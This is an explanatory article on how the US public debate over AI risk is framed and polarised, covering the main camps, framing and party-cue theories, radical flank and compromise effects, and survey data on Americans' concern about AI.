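# Framing and polarisation in the public debate over AI risk, including positions presented as moderate

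## The camps in the AI risk debate and what framing and polarisation mean

The public debate over AI risk is about how dangerous AI is, which dangers matter most, and what governments and companies should do about them. A small circle of researchers argued about this for years, and since 2023 politicians, company executives, journalists and voters have joined in. One part of the debate concerns existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Another concerns immediate harms, which AI already causes or soon could, such as bias, fraud, job loss and harm to children.

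The participants also argue about each other. They variously describe people who warn of catastrophe as a fringe, the scientific mainstream or a party faction, and several present their own position as the sensible middle. Communication scholars call this kind of description framing. Political scientists call divisions among the public polarisation, though they use the word for several different things. Most of the data on both come from the United States.

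### The main camps

Observers disagree about how many camps there are. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) describes three, while Gage's *The AI Factions* describes six, with data up to September 2026. Some of these observers also have a stake in the debate. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen discloses working for an organisation that takes money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder on the safety side. The five groups described here are a rough division, and many people belong to two of them.

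People who fear extinction or loss of control expect AI systems to become far more capable than humans, and doubt that anyone knows how to control them. Many came to the subject through effective altruism, a philosophical and charitable movement. They want limits on the most advanced systems but disagree sharply about how strict those limits should be. Gage contrasts the "purists" around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who want to shut development down, with Coefficient Giving and the AI company Anthropic. Some in the camp see Anthropic as their best hope, while others see it as hypocritical. Opponents call people in this camp "doomers", a mostly hostile label.

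A second group puts immediate harms first, such as discrimination by automated systems, deepfakes and surveillance. Many of its members think talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is hurting now. Writers often call this group the "ethics" camp and the first group the "safety" camp. Both names are a little misleading, since preventing fraud is also a safety matter and preventing extinction is also an ethical aim. The two groups compete for the same regulators' attention, and Gage reports that old quarrels between them still cause resentment.

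Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible with little regulation. They expect AI to bring cures for diseases and rapid economic growth, so they believe delaying it means more people will die. Many add that the United States is in a race with China and must not hesitate. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* puts the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, formerly the White House "AI czar", in this camp. It describes the camp as the smallest of three on the American right and the strongest inside the Trump administration. One of their central demands is federal preemption, a national law that stops states from making their own AI rules.

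*AI populism's warning shots* (Sun, 2026) defines AI populism as a worldview that treats AI as an elite project that billionaires push onto an unwilling public. On this view, it hardly matters whether a chatbot is useful. Gage similarly argues that the other factions differ over what AI is, while the populists ask who has power. Populists on the left campaign for a moratorium on new data centres and talk about surveillance and concentrated wealth. On the right, Senator Josh Hawley and the broadcaster Steve Bannon talk about displaced workers, children and what Bannon calls "technofeudalism". The American Conservative notes the influence of Christian social thought among their allies.

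Finally, some people inside AI companies both build the technology and warn about it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic are the best known. They usually argue that someone will build advanced AI anyway, so it is better for cautious developers to lead. Both supporters of a halt and accelerationists are suspicious of them. Supporters of a halt see people racing to build the very thing they call dangerous. Many accelerationists, by Gage's account, see "safety" as cover for regulatory capture, in which established companies get rules written that keep rivals out.

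### Why the camps do not form one line

*The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* describes three positions, which it calls "AI Doomers", "AI Realists" and "AI Boosters", and observes that any two of them will unite against the third on some important issue. Doomers and Realists agree that AI poses serious risks and that Boosters play them down. Realists and Boosters agree that extinction is not a major worry at present. Boosters and Doomers agree that AI is advancing very fast and may match human abilities within years, which Realists deny. This is a good reason not to arrange the camps on a single line from worried to unworried, since whichever group is placed in the middle, the other two agree against it on some issue. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's "AI triad" of accelerationists, safetyists and skeptics, which Tech Policy Press' *The Age of AI Anxiety and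 the Hope of Democratic Resistance* adopts, divides the debate in much the same way.

The populists also ask who should control the technology, and this question has produced even stranger alliances. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to put a moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders opposed it from the left, and Bannon, Hawley and the libertarian senator Rand Paul opposed it from the right. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported more such pairings in August 2026. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, was looking for common ground with libertarian Republicans on surveillance. A group called Humans First claimed to speak for Trump's base on AI, but a source told Axios that nobody in the group had any influence in the White House.

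Other issues divide people within the same camp. Sacks and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, favour selling advanced chips to China, but the American Enterprise Institute, otherwise friendly to AI, opposes it. Building unions want the construction jobs that data centres bring, whatever other unions think of AI. People who use the same words may also disagree about what they mean. According to Gage's glossary, "safety" can mean preventing extinction, preventing discrimination or protecting children, depending on the speaker.

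This makes "the middle" hard to locate. The American Conservative places a large group of Republicans, including most of those in elected office, between the sceptics and the techno-optimists. They will ask data centres to pay more for electricity, but they usually side with the optimists and avoid the stricter bills. Whether that is a middle position depends on the question being asked and the people included in the comparison.

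### From specialist books to national politics

For years the fear of extinction from AI appeared mostly in specialist writing, such as Yudkowsky's papers and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). *The Precipice* (2020), by another philosopher, Toby Ord, gave it a prominent place and was widely read among effective altruists. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the subject reached newspapers within months. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the heads of the largest companies had not signed, and that Yudkowsky had gone much further in *Time* magazine, writing that stopping AI might require airstrikes on rogue data centres. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, a guide published that spring,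 called the worldviews in the debate "once-fringe".

The company leaders did sign the next statement, a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but gave no argument and proposed no policy. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of computing's Turing Award, as well as Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, put the number of executives, researchers and engineers at more than 350. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported a short preamble, which explained that people can find it difficult to voice concern about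 the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to overcome this difficulty. So the organisers wanted to make the view more respectable as well as to express it, and they did this mainly through the list of names.

Politicians in Washington were already dealing with AI risk in 2023, when Altman testified before the Senate and President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. In Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance promised an AI policy that would deregulate, weaken America's adversaries and put workers at its centre, which UnHerd interpreted as an attempt to satisfy rival factions. After the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, President Trump signed an order in December 2025 telling officials to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. Sanders and Schneier (2026) argued in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that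 this order defined the opposing sides for the 2026 elections. Gage counts more than $185 million raised by the industry's political committees and nonprofits. In one Democratic primary in New York, groups favouring regulation spent $21.3 million on Alex Bores, who wrote a state AI safety law, against $8.2 million from an industry-backed group, and Bores lost. Michael Bloomberg separately gave about $10 million to help the winner, so the spending was more even than those two figures suggest. *AI populism's warning shots* opens with two attacks on Altman's home in April 2026 and gunfire at the house of an Indiana councilman who had approved a data centre. By September 2026, the president was campaigning against the warnings coming from inside AI companies.

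### Frames

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some of its aspects more prominent than others. In the classic account, *Framing* (Entman, 1993), a communicator does this in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, who or what causes it, how to judge those responsible, or what to do. A text may do only some of these things, and what it leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. The 2023 statement defines the problem as extinction and suggests a global remedy by comparing it with nuclear war. It does not mention jobs or bias, and it names no culprit, whereas an AI populist describing the same industry would begin by saying who is to blame.

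Researchers distinguish two sorts of framing, and the difference affects how one should read an experiment. Emphasis frames stress different facts or considerations. Entman cites research on attitudes to AIDS in which a majority supported the rights of people with the disease when the survey question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Equivalent wordings, by contrast, present one and the same fact in different words. The standard example, which Entman also describes, is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600:

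- One version offered a programme that would save 200 people for certain, or a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Here 72% chose the certain option.
- The other version offered a programme under which 400 people would die for certain, or a gamble with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option.

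Saving 200 of 600 people and letting 400 of 600 die are the same outcome, so only the wording changed people's answers, which is hard to defend as good reasoning. A change of mind after an emphasis frame is easier to defend, because the reader may have learned something or remembered a consideration that deserves weight. For AI, "a 10% chance of catastrophe" and "a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe" would be equivalent wordings. Messages about extinction or lost jobs are emphasis frames, and the public debate consists mostly of these. Calling a view fringe or mainstream is also an emphasis frame, since it stresses a claim about who holds the view, and that claim can be true or false.

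Frames can also mark the limits of respectable opinion. Entman's example is American news coverage before the 1991 Gulf War, which focused on whether to go to war soon or try sanctions first. Journalists did not treat negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait as news because it lay outside this frame, so few people heard the case for it. But Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone, and that a reader with firm convictions may reject the conclusion it suggests.

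### Three meanings of polarisation

Issue polarisation means that opinions on an issue move towards opposite extremes. Sorting means that opinions line up with party membership, whether or not they become more extreme. The invented figures below show how much the two can differ, using two parties of equal size and a question about AI with three possible answers. The party gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of each party that answer "strict rules".

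| Percentage wanting strict / some / no rules | Party A | Party B | Whole public | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 / 40 / 30 | 30 / 40 / 30 | 30 / 40 / 30 | 0 |
| After sorting alone | 50 / 40 / 10 | 10 / 40 / 50 | 30 / 40 / 30 | 40 |
| After issue polarisation alone | 45 / 10 / 45 | 45 / 10 / 45 | 45 / 10 / 45 | 0 |

Sorting alone produces a 40-point gap between the two parties without changing the opinions of the public as a whole. If issue polarisation occurs without sorting, people move away from the middle, but a pollster who compared only the two parties would not see the change.

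Both patterns have occurred. Fiorina (2024), in *Once More Unto the Breach*, argues that the United States has mostly sorted. Until the early 1990s, the average Democrat and the average Republican differed little on abortion. They have since moved far apart, while overall opinion changed little for decades. Fiorina's example of polarisation without sorting is the Vietnam War, when the Democratic Party contained both the protesters and many of the workers who beat them up. Sorting tends to go furthest among candidates, donors and activists, and about a quarter of Republicans still say that abortion should always be a woman's own choice. A fight between politicians over AI therefore need not mean that their voters have split in the same way.

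*America's Polarized Public* (2013), published in The American Interest as a reply to Fiorina's earlier work, rejects the distinction between sorting and polarisation. It calls them two sides of the same phenomenon and finds the trend in a large majority of the public, not only among activists. Part of the disagreement is about measurement. As Fiorina points out, combining many issues into one index makes people whose opinions have merely become more consistent look more extreme. This problem mostly disappears on a single issue such as AI, provided that a survey reports the full spread of answers as well as the party averages.

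Affective polarisation is dislike of the other party's supporters, whatever their views on issues. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Americans' ratings of the opposing party have fallen steadily since the late 1980s, while ratings of their own have hardly changed. Fiorina (2024), in *What About Affective Polarization?*, doubts that these ratings show hatred. In one well-known survey, about a quarter of Republicans and a fifth of Democrats said they would be upset if their child married someone from the other party. When the political scientist Eitan Hersh asked baseball fans the same question about a rival team's supporters, 17 to 20% said they would be upset. Some of the hostility people express in surveys is probably insincere, and some reflects real disagreement over policy, which the thermometer cannot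 separate from plain dislike.

This leaves three questions about the AI debate. Does calling a view fringe or mainstream change people's minds? Is a self-described moderate position actually in the middle, given that the camps don't fall along a single scale? And has the public divided over AI, and if so, have opinions become more extreme, have people sorted by party, or does each side like the other less?

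## Theory: why calling a view fringe, mainstream or moderate could change minds

Most people cannot check for themselves whether advanced AI will escape human control. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down guests' arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman interview podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, such as how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure, and rarely about present facts. Listeners cannot look up who is right, so it is fairly reasonable for them to ask who holds each view and how many people share it. Calling a view "fringe" or "mainstream" gives them an answer, accurate or not. Political scientists, sociologists and consumer researchers have proposed several ways in which that answer could change opinions, though nearly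 all of them wrote before AI was a political issue.

### Party cues

A party cue is information that a party or its leader supports or opposes something, which people use to form their own view. The best-known account of how such cues work is the Receive-Accept-Sample model, from the political scientist John Zaller's book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Magazinnik, in *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, a set of lecture slides, quotes its axioms:

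- People receive a message only if they come across it and understand it, which is likelier the more closely they follow the issue.
- They resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. Poorly informed people generally accept what reaches them.
- When a pollster asks for their opinion, they average the considerations that come to mind, and recent ones come to mind most easily.

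On this view, people do not hold finished opinions. Zaller (1992), in *Basic processes of “attitude change”*, treats a change of opinion as a shift in the balance of considerations rather than a conversion. Someone may have read both that AI will cure diseases and that it may escape control, and their survey answer will depend partly on which story is fresher in their mind.

The share of people a message persuades is the share who receive it multiplied by the share of recipients who accept it. Suppose nobody in either party yet worries about losing control of AI, and 60% of each party receive a warning. If 50% of Party A's recipients and 10% of Party B's accept it, the warning persuades 30% of Party A (0.6 × 0.5) and 6% of Party B (0.6 × 0.1). The table compares this invented case with two others.

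| | Hear the warning | Hearers who accept it, A / B | Moved, A / B | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of both parties endorse it | 60% | 50% / 50% | 30% / 30% | 0 |
| Party B's leaders reject it | 60% | 50% / 10% | 30% / 6% | 24 |
| The same, with more news coverage | 90% | 50% / 10% | 45% / 9% | 36 |

In the last row, worry has grown in both parties, and so has the gap between them. The extra coverage would look like a success to a campaigner who considered only total worry and polarising to a commentator who considered only the gap.

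The model also implies that a label can change minds by telling people which party a view belongs to. A Republican who hears an engineer warn about AI has no particular reason to resist, because nothing in the warning conflicts with being a Republican. If a trusted politician then describes the engineer's cause as a Democratic project, the listener has a reason to resist, and acceptance may fall from something like 50% to 10%. The word "fringe" alone does not link the view to a party. If party cues are what matters, calling the view "fringe" should leave the party gap roughly where it was, while calling it "a front for Democratic donors" should widen it.

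These effects can be large when conditions favour them. Zaller (1992), in *The mainstream and polarization effects*, describes what happened after President Richard Nixon announced wage and price controls in 1971, reversing his administration's earlier policy. Support among Republican activists, who follow politics most closely and had the most reason to trust Nixon, rose from 37% to 82% almost overnight. Commentators across the political spectrum praised the decision, and in the following weeks the public as a whole became about 10 percentage points more favourable.

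The Vietnam War shows what happens when agreement among leaders breaks down. The most telling evidence in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012), a reassessment of the book twenty years on, comes from changes in liberal opinion between 1964 and 1966. Moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war, because the pro-war message was still louder and was all that most of them heard. Highly informed liberals turned against it, because they had picked up a new, fainter anti-war message from people they trusted. It is hard to see why the two groups would have moved in opposite directions if liberals had simply been reasoning their way to a conclusion. For AI, the model implies that a leader's attack on the warnings should first reach the supporters who follow politics closely, while inattentive supporters might go on worrying for some time.

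This part of the theory has not always held up when tested. In *The RAS Model*, Dobrzynska and Blais (2005) examined a survey of 3,609 voters from Canada's 1988 election, which the parties fought over a free-trade agreement with the United States. As Zaller would expect, 65% of the most politically aware third knew where the parties stood on ties with the United States, compared with 30% of the least aware third. But among voters who had received the messages, the less aware connected them with their own leanings just as well as the more aware did. Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that in a hard-fought campaign everyone who hears the parties can work out which side they are on. This evidence comes from only one election, but it suggests that if AI became a central campaign issue, the party gap could spread quickly beyond political enthusiasts.

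Zaller also came to think that the book had overstated leaders' influence. Politicians often guess what voters will want at the next election and adopt that position. President John F. Kennedy privately expected to fail in Vietnam but believed that voters would punish him for losing it to communism. So when leaders and their voters agree about AI, the voters may have influenced the leaders. Zaller also cites Gabriel Lenz's finding that partisans adopt their leader's position on an issue but give it little weight when they vote. Even a wide party gap in polls about AI could therefore decide very few elections.

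### Perceived norms

People may also care about being outnumbered, whatever their party. The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann became interested in this after the 1965 West German election. According to AURA Lab's *Spiral of silence*, the two main parties were level in voting intentions that year while expectations of who would win swung sharply. In *The Spiral of Silence*, Noelle-Neumann (1974) explained how such perceptions could reinforce themselves. People fear isolation, so they watch which opinions are gaining ground. They speak up if they think their side is winning and keep quiet if they think it is losing. The opinion that seems to be winning is then heard more often, which makes it look stronger than it is and silences more of its opponents.

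To measure willingness to speak, Noelle-Neumann asked West Germans to imagine a long train journey on which other passengers began discussing a controversial subject. In August 1972 she compared two groups who both expected socialism to establish itself in the country. Among the 229 who welcomed the prospect, 53% would have joined the conversation, compared with 28% of the 388 who thought it a danger. The smaller group therefore had more willing speakers, about 121 to 109, and a passenger who judged opinion by the conversation would have taken the smaller group for the majority. Interest in politics did not explain the difference, which appeared among people with and without that interest.

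Social psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. A spiral of silence can produce this mistake, and Noelle-Neumann expected that a majority that believed itself a minority would then shrink as people changed their minds. The theory implies that calling fear of extinction from AI "fringe" could silence people who hold it, even if they are numerous. Publishing the true numbers should have the opposite effect. The organisers of the 2023 statement on extinction risk seem to have counted on a similar effect when they published their long list of signatories.

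How people expect opinion to change may matter more than how it is divided now. When Noelle-Neumann asked in 1971 about recognising East Germany, supporters and opponents were about equal in number, and about half of each side believed that most people agreed with them. But 70% of supporters expected their side to grow within a year, compared with 29% of opponents. Noelle-Neumann hypothesised that people gain confidence from expecting their side to grow. If so, "more and more scientists are worried" would be a stronger message than "most scientists are worried".

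On two subjects, Noelle-Neumann found minorities of 17 to 25% who were at least as willing to talk as the majority, and concluded that a long struggle can leave a hard core of people who have got used to isolation. In the AI debate, if critics call all worry about catastrophe fringe, mildly worried people may stop mentioning it while committed campaigners for a halt keep speaking. Those still speaking in public would then fit the label better than worried people as a whole do.

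How much of this happens in practice is uncertain. Fuchs et al. (1991) tested the central claim with a survey designed for the purpose and found that people's willingness to speak in public was unrelated to whether they thought they were in the majority. The train question also concerns an imaginary conversation with strangers, and people may keep quiet on a train for many reasons besides fear of isolation.

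### The Overton window and radical flanks

The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians can support without endangering their re-election. It is named after Joseph Overton, a senior vice-president of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. Commentators on AI often describe demands to halt development as attempts to shift the window so that milder proposals, such as mandatory safety testing, seem ordinary.

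The Overton window, as originally conceived, describes what politicians dare to support at a given moment, and it gives no reason to expect that an extreme demand will help a moderate one. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window* quotes an explanation from the Mackinac Center, the think tank behind the idea, that the window moves when ideas change in society and not when they change among politicians. This leaves out why ideas change in society. The Center allows that a few exceptional leaders can move the window by themselves, but that makes the idea even harder to test, since anyone who succeeds can be counted as one of them. If a senator proposes a halt to AI development and is re-elected, either the halt was inside the window or the senator moved it, and if the senator loses, the halt was outside it, so the idea fits either result.

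Research on social movements describes a radical flank effect, in which the actions of a movement's radical groups improve or damage the reputation and effectiveness of its moderates. Haines adds in *Radical Flank Effects* that whether a group counts as radical or moderate generally depends on how far outside audiences consider its aims, language and tactics legitimate. A group can therefore come to be seen as moderate without changing its position, if a more alarming group appears beside it.

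The classic case is the American civil rights movement. As militant Black Power groups emerged and riots broke out in the cities, moderate organisations received more support and money. According to a review in Southern Changes, Haines's book is mainly about the money, but it also counts laws such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 as gains for the moderates, because Congress passed them during a racial crisis and they met the moderates' long-standing demands. But much else was changing in the 1960s, and nobody can observe what the moderates would have won without the militants.

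Research on the Texas women's movement, cited by Chenoweth and Schock (2015), gives a smaller but clearer example of how radicals might help moderates. Moderates in the movement publicly distanced themselves from radicals and so gained a hearing from political elites. The radicals were useful because the moderates could point to them as a contrast. If an audience does not notice or believe the difference, the same radicals will discredit everyone associated with them. Opponents make this more likely when they use "doomer" for both people who want a worldwide halt and people who want safety tests. Moderates then have an incentive to distinguish themselves more sharply from radicals, even if doing so somewhat harms people who share most of their fears.

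### The compromise effect

A proposal might also gain support simply from lying between two others. The evidence for this comes from research on shopping. In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) assumed that people who are unsure what they want choose the option they can most easily justify. The study compares choices between two products, B and C, with choices among B, C and a third product, D. The products have two attributes, and whichever is better on one is worse on the other. D is more extreme than C, so adding it makes C the middle option. If people had fixed preferences, D should take most of its buyers from C, its nearest competitor. Simonson predicted that C would instead gain ground against B, because a buyer who cannot say which attribute matters more can defend C as combining both.

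In the experiments, products tended to gain share when they became the compromise option, and the effect tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choice to others. Someone who does not know what those others prefer runs the least risk of a large mistake by choosing the middle option.

Suppose, for example, that people are evenly split between no new AI rules and mandatory safety testing. If some people then propose halting development, support might become 30% for no new rules, 45% for testing and 25% for a halt. Testing has fallen from 50% to 45%, but it now leads the option of no new rules by 15 points instead of tying with it. An advocate of testing could therefore welcome the halt's supporters without agreeing with them.

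In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky (1992) used the name extremeness aversion for the general principle that options are less appealing at the end of a range than inside it. *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute Balance Effects in Choice* (2004) distinguishes cases where the middle option gains against both of its neighbours from cases where it gains against only one. In the second kind of case, a proposal to test AI models might look better compared with a halt but no better compared with having no rules.

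There are two reasons to be careful about applying this to politics. First, a researcher chooses the options in an experiment, but the participants choose them in a public debate. Someone who wants to appear moderate can often pick a convenient pair of extremes, as some companies and political groups have tried to do. The camps in the AI debate also do not lie on one line. Second, a medium-priced camera of medium quality may suit a buyer who cares about both price and quality, but a compromise between two forecasts is not more likely to be right because it lies between them, even if it is good politics. Among the podcast guests, the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace with dangerous AI, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy holds that there would be no second chance after a failure. Koçak and colleagues judged 82% of the opposing pairs of conclusions on existential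 risk to be incompatible, compared with 37% on employment.

### How a new issue becomes partisan

Party cues can only work once the parties have taken sides, which they often have not done on a new issue. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied how parties come to take sides, using a survey of American state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and four case studies of state AI laws. They identify four possible triggers of partisan conflict: how politicians define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to.

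About 65% of the legislators wanted to start regulating AI at once, with no significant difference between the parties, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called its social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties divided on some more specific questions. Formal government regulation was favoured by 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans. On police use of AI, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits, but for self-driving vehicles the figures were 28% and 31%. Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators invited took part, so small differences mean little, but the gap on policing is large.

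A bill's sponsor can avoid an issue that triggers opposition, as one did in Idaho. In 2019 a Republican legislator there proposed a bill on software that courts use to assess defendants before trial. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias, but opponents disputed that any bias existed. The sponsor dropped the requirement and talked about transparency and "black box" technology instead, and the bill passed unanimously. The bail industry, whose business the software threatened, also helped the bill. In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that made employers tell applicants when AI would review their video interviews, but a small group of Republicans voted against a 2021 amendment that required some employers to report applicants' race.

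Colorado provides the closest comparison. In 2021, civil rights and consumer groups opposed the insurance industry over a bill on insurers' use of AI. The central question was racial discrimination, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, a tougher bill restricting facial recognition won Republican votes. Six academics testified or submitted evidence in favour, only two witnesses testified against, and the bill covered schools as well as the police. Jacobson and colleagues call the general tactic of attaching a new issue to the existing policy area where the politics are most favourable "subsystem shopping".

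According to the study, the early agreement was also partly an illusion. Democrats may have accepted weak rules as a first step, and Republicans to avoid stronger ones. Because the study covers only laws that passed, it cannot show how often partisanship stopped a bill.

None of these laws concerned extinction, so applying the triggers to it is guesswork. The problem itself looks favourable because it is new and neither party has a long-standing position on it. The proposed remedies look much less favourable, since a licensing system or a ban requires a strong central government. The list of participants could be favourable or unfavourable, depending on whether the public comes to associate the warnings with scientists or with one party's donors.

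Activists can also force the parties apart. In Zaller's account of the abortion debate, feminists won influence over Democratic nominations in the 1970s, and religious conservatives won influence over Republican ones from the 1980s, despite resistance from established members of both parties. The parties then offered voters a clear choice, and voters' party and views on abortion gradually aligned. Among the best-informed citizens in one long-running study, the correlation between party and abortion attitudes rose from 0.04 in 1982 to 0.36 in 1997, as some changed their views and some changed party. Both sides of the AI debate are now spending large sums on congressional primaries, where the same process could begin.

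### Where the predictions conflict

According to the compromise effect, a loud demand to halt AI should help people who propose something milder. Radical flank research allows that it may help or hurt them. An experiment could test this by showing everyone the same moderate proposal, after showing a random half of them the extreme demand. If support for the proposal is lower in that half, the extreme demand has discredited it. Higher support could come from the compromise effect or from an improvement in the moderates' reputation, and varying who makes the extreme demand would help to distinguish the two. The compromise effect depends only on the position of the options, so it should appear even if the extreme demand comes from people with no connection to the moderates. An effect on reputation should be strongest when the audience associates the two groups. The result may also depend on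 the audience, since a group can become less popular with the public while politicians become keener to meet it.

If the spiral of silence theory is right, telling people that most others worry about AI should make worried people more willing to say so, perhaps before anyone's private opinion changes. A survey therefore has to measure opinions and willingness to speak separately. If people respond to party cues instead, the effect should depend on which group's majority they hear about. "Most Americans" should move both parties in the same direction, while "most Democrats" should move Democrats and leave Republicans unmoved or hostile, especially those who follow politics closely.

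The simple version of Zaller's model does not explain hostility. In it, people who reject a message stay where they were, so a warning that fails with Republicans should leave them no less worried than before. *Information, Values, and Opinion* (Zaller, 1991) extends the model to two opposing messages. In that version, people can move away from a warning because they have also heard and accepted the reply. If Republicans became less worried only after a Republican leader had answered the warning, the answer would be the likelier cause, and the claim about a majority might have done no harm by itself.

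## Surveys of concern: how worried people are and how far the parties differ

Testing any of these predictions requires knowing how worried people already are about AI and how far Democrats and Republicans differ. American pollsters have asked about this often, but their results can look contradictory. In a 2023 poll, almost three-quarters of Americans hardly worried about AI from day to day, while in a 2026 poll, almost three-quarters were concerned that it could threaten human survival. Opinion did change in those three years, but much of the contrast arises because the polls asked different questions.

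### What the wording changes

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published on the website Our World in Data, compares five American surveys from 2026. In every survey, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one. All five used probability samples, drawn at random so that nearly everyone in the population could be chosen. Quinnipiac University dialled randomly generated telephone numbers. Pew Research Center, Gallup, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos used online panels that recruit their members at random, mostly by writing to randomly selected addresses.

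The gap between negative and positive views of AI depends on the answers a survey offers. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% chose the middle answer. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good. A similar share, 55%, chose harm, but a much larger share than in Pew's survey, 34%, chose good.

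If the same people had answered both questions, about two-thirds of those who told Pew they were equally concerned and excited would have had to choose "more good" to produce Quinnipiac's result. The comparison is loose, because one question is about feelings and the other about consequences, but it suggests that many people in this group expect AI to be useful on balance. Negative views outnumber positive ones by more than five to one in Pew's survey and by about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's, so a journalist can cite a good survey to portray the public as either hostile or merely wary.

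The results in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), which reports an earlier survey than the one Roser used, fall between them. 42% expected AI's effect on the United States over the next ten years to be negative, 17% positive, and 32% equally positive and negative. On building data centres nearby, 49% were opposed, 21% in favour and 30% neutral. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that Gallup found 70% opposed, in results from May. Annenberg's neutral option probably explains part of that difference too.

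Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked about risks and benefits separately in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults conducted in October 2025. They found that 86% thought AI at least somewhat risky for society and 75% thought it at least somewhat beneficial. Those shares add up to 161%, so at least 61% of people must have given both answers. Most Americans who worry about AI therefore also expect something good from it. Strong feelings, however, are mostly negative. In the Ipsos survey that Roser cites, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

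Roser left out polls based on opt-in panels, whose members sign themselves up. Pollsters weight such samples, counting some people's answers more heavily so that the sample resembles the population. Weighting can correct for having too few pensioners, but not for any differences between pensioners who join online panels and those who don't. This could matter more for AI than for most subjects, because people who answer surveys online are probably more at ease with technology than other people.

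Some panel members also answer carelessly. Roser's example is an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. Careless answers can greatly inflate a rare opinion. Suppose that a fifth of a panel answers yes-or-no questions at random. Half of those answers will be "yes", so an opinion that 3% of people really hold will appear to have 12% support, while one that 52% hold will still appear to have 52%. Random answers also shrink differences between groups, so a true party gap of 20 points will look like 16. An opt-in poll may therefore show fairly well whether most people are uneasy about AI, but give a poor estimate of how many think it will certainly kill everyone.

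### Fear of extinction and everyday worry

In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". According to Roser, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, for a total of 73%. This is evidence against the claim that fear of extinction is a fringe view.

This figure is weaker evidence than it first appears. Roser concludes from it that most Americans believe there is a risk, but they may think the risk is very small. Given the stakes, someone could sensibly be "somewhat concerned" whether they put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand or one in three. On Zaller's account, the pollster would also have affected the answers by raising the subject of human survival.

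Few people mentioned such a fear when Pew asked them to explain their views in their own words. In a November 2021 survey (Pew Research Center, 2022), 37% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI. Among them, 19% mentioned lost jobs, 16% privacy, surveillance or hacking, and 12% the loss of human connection and human qualities. Only 8% mentioned AI becoming too powerful, or about 3% of all adults. The survey took place a year before ChatGPT was released, and more people would probably mention this fear now. But part of the gap between 3% and 73% must exist because people are more likely to agree with a fear when asked about it than to raise it themselves.

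The 2023 poll by the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans how much they worried about AI in daily life, and 72% said little or not at all. That same year, Pew found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI. These results are compatible because Pew asked which feeling was stronger, not how strong either was. Someone who rarely thinks about AI and mildly dislikes it would still be more concerned than excited. The Rethink Priorities question comes closer to measuring salience, which is how much an issue is on people's minds or affects their vote. The poll is now three years old and is useful mainly as a record of how little AI mattered to most people in spring 2023, when AI developers began signing statements about extinction.

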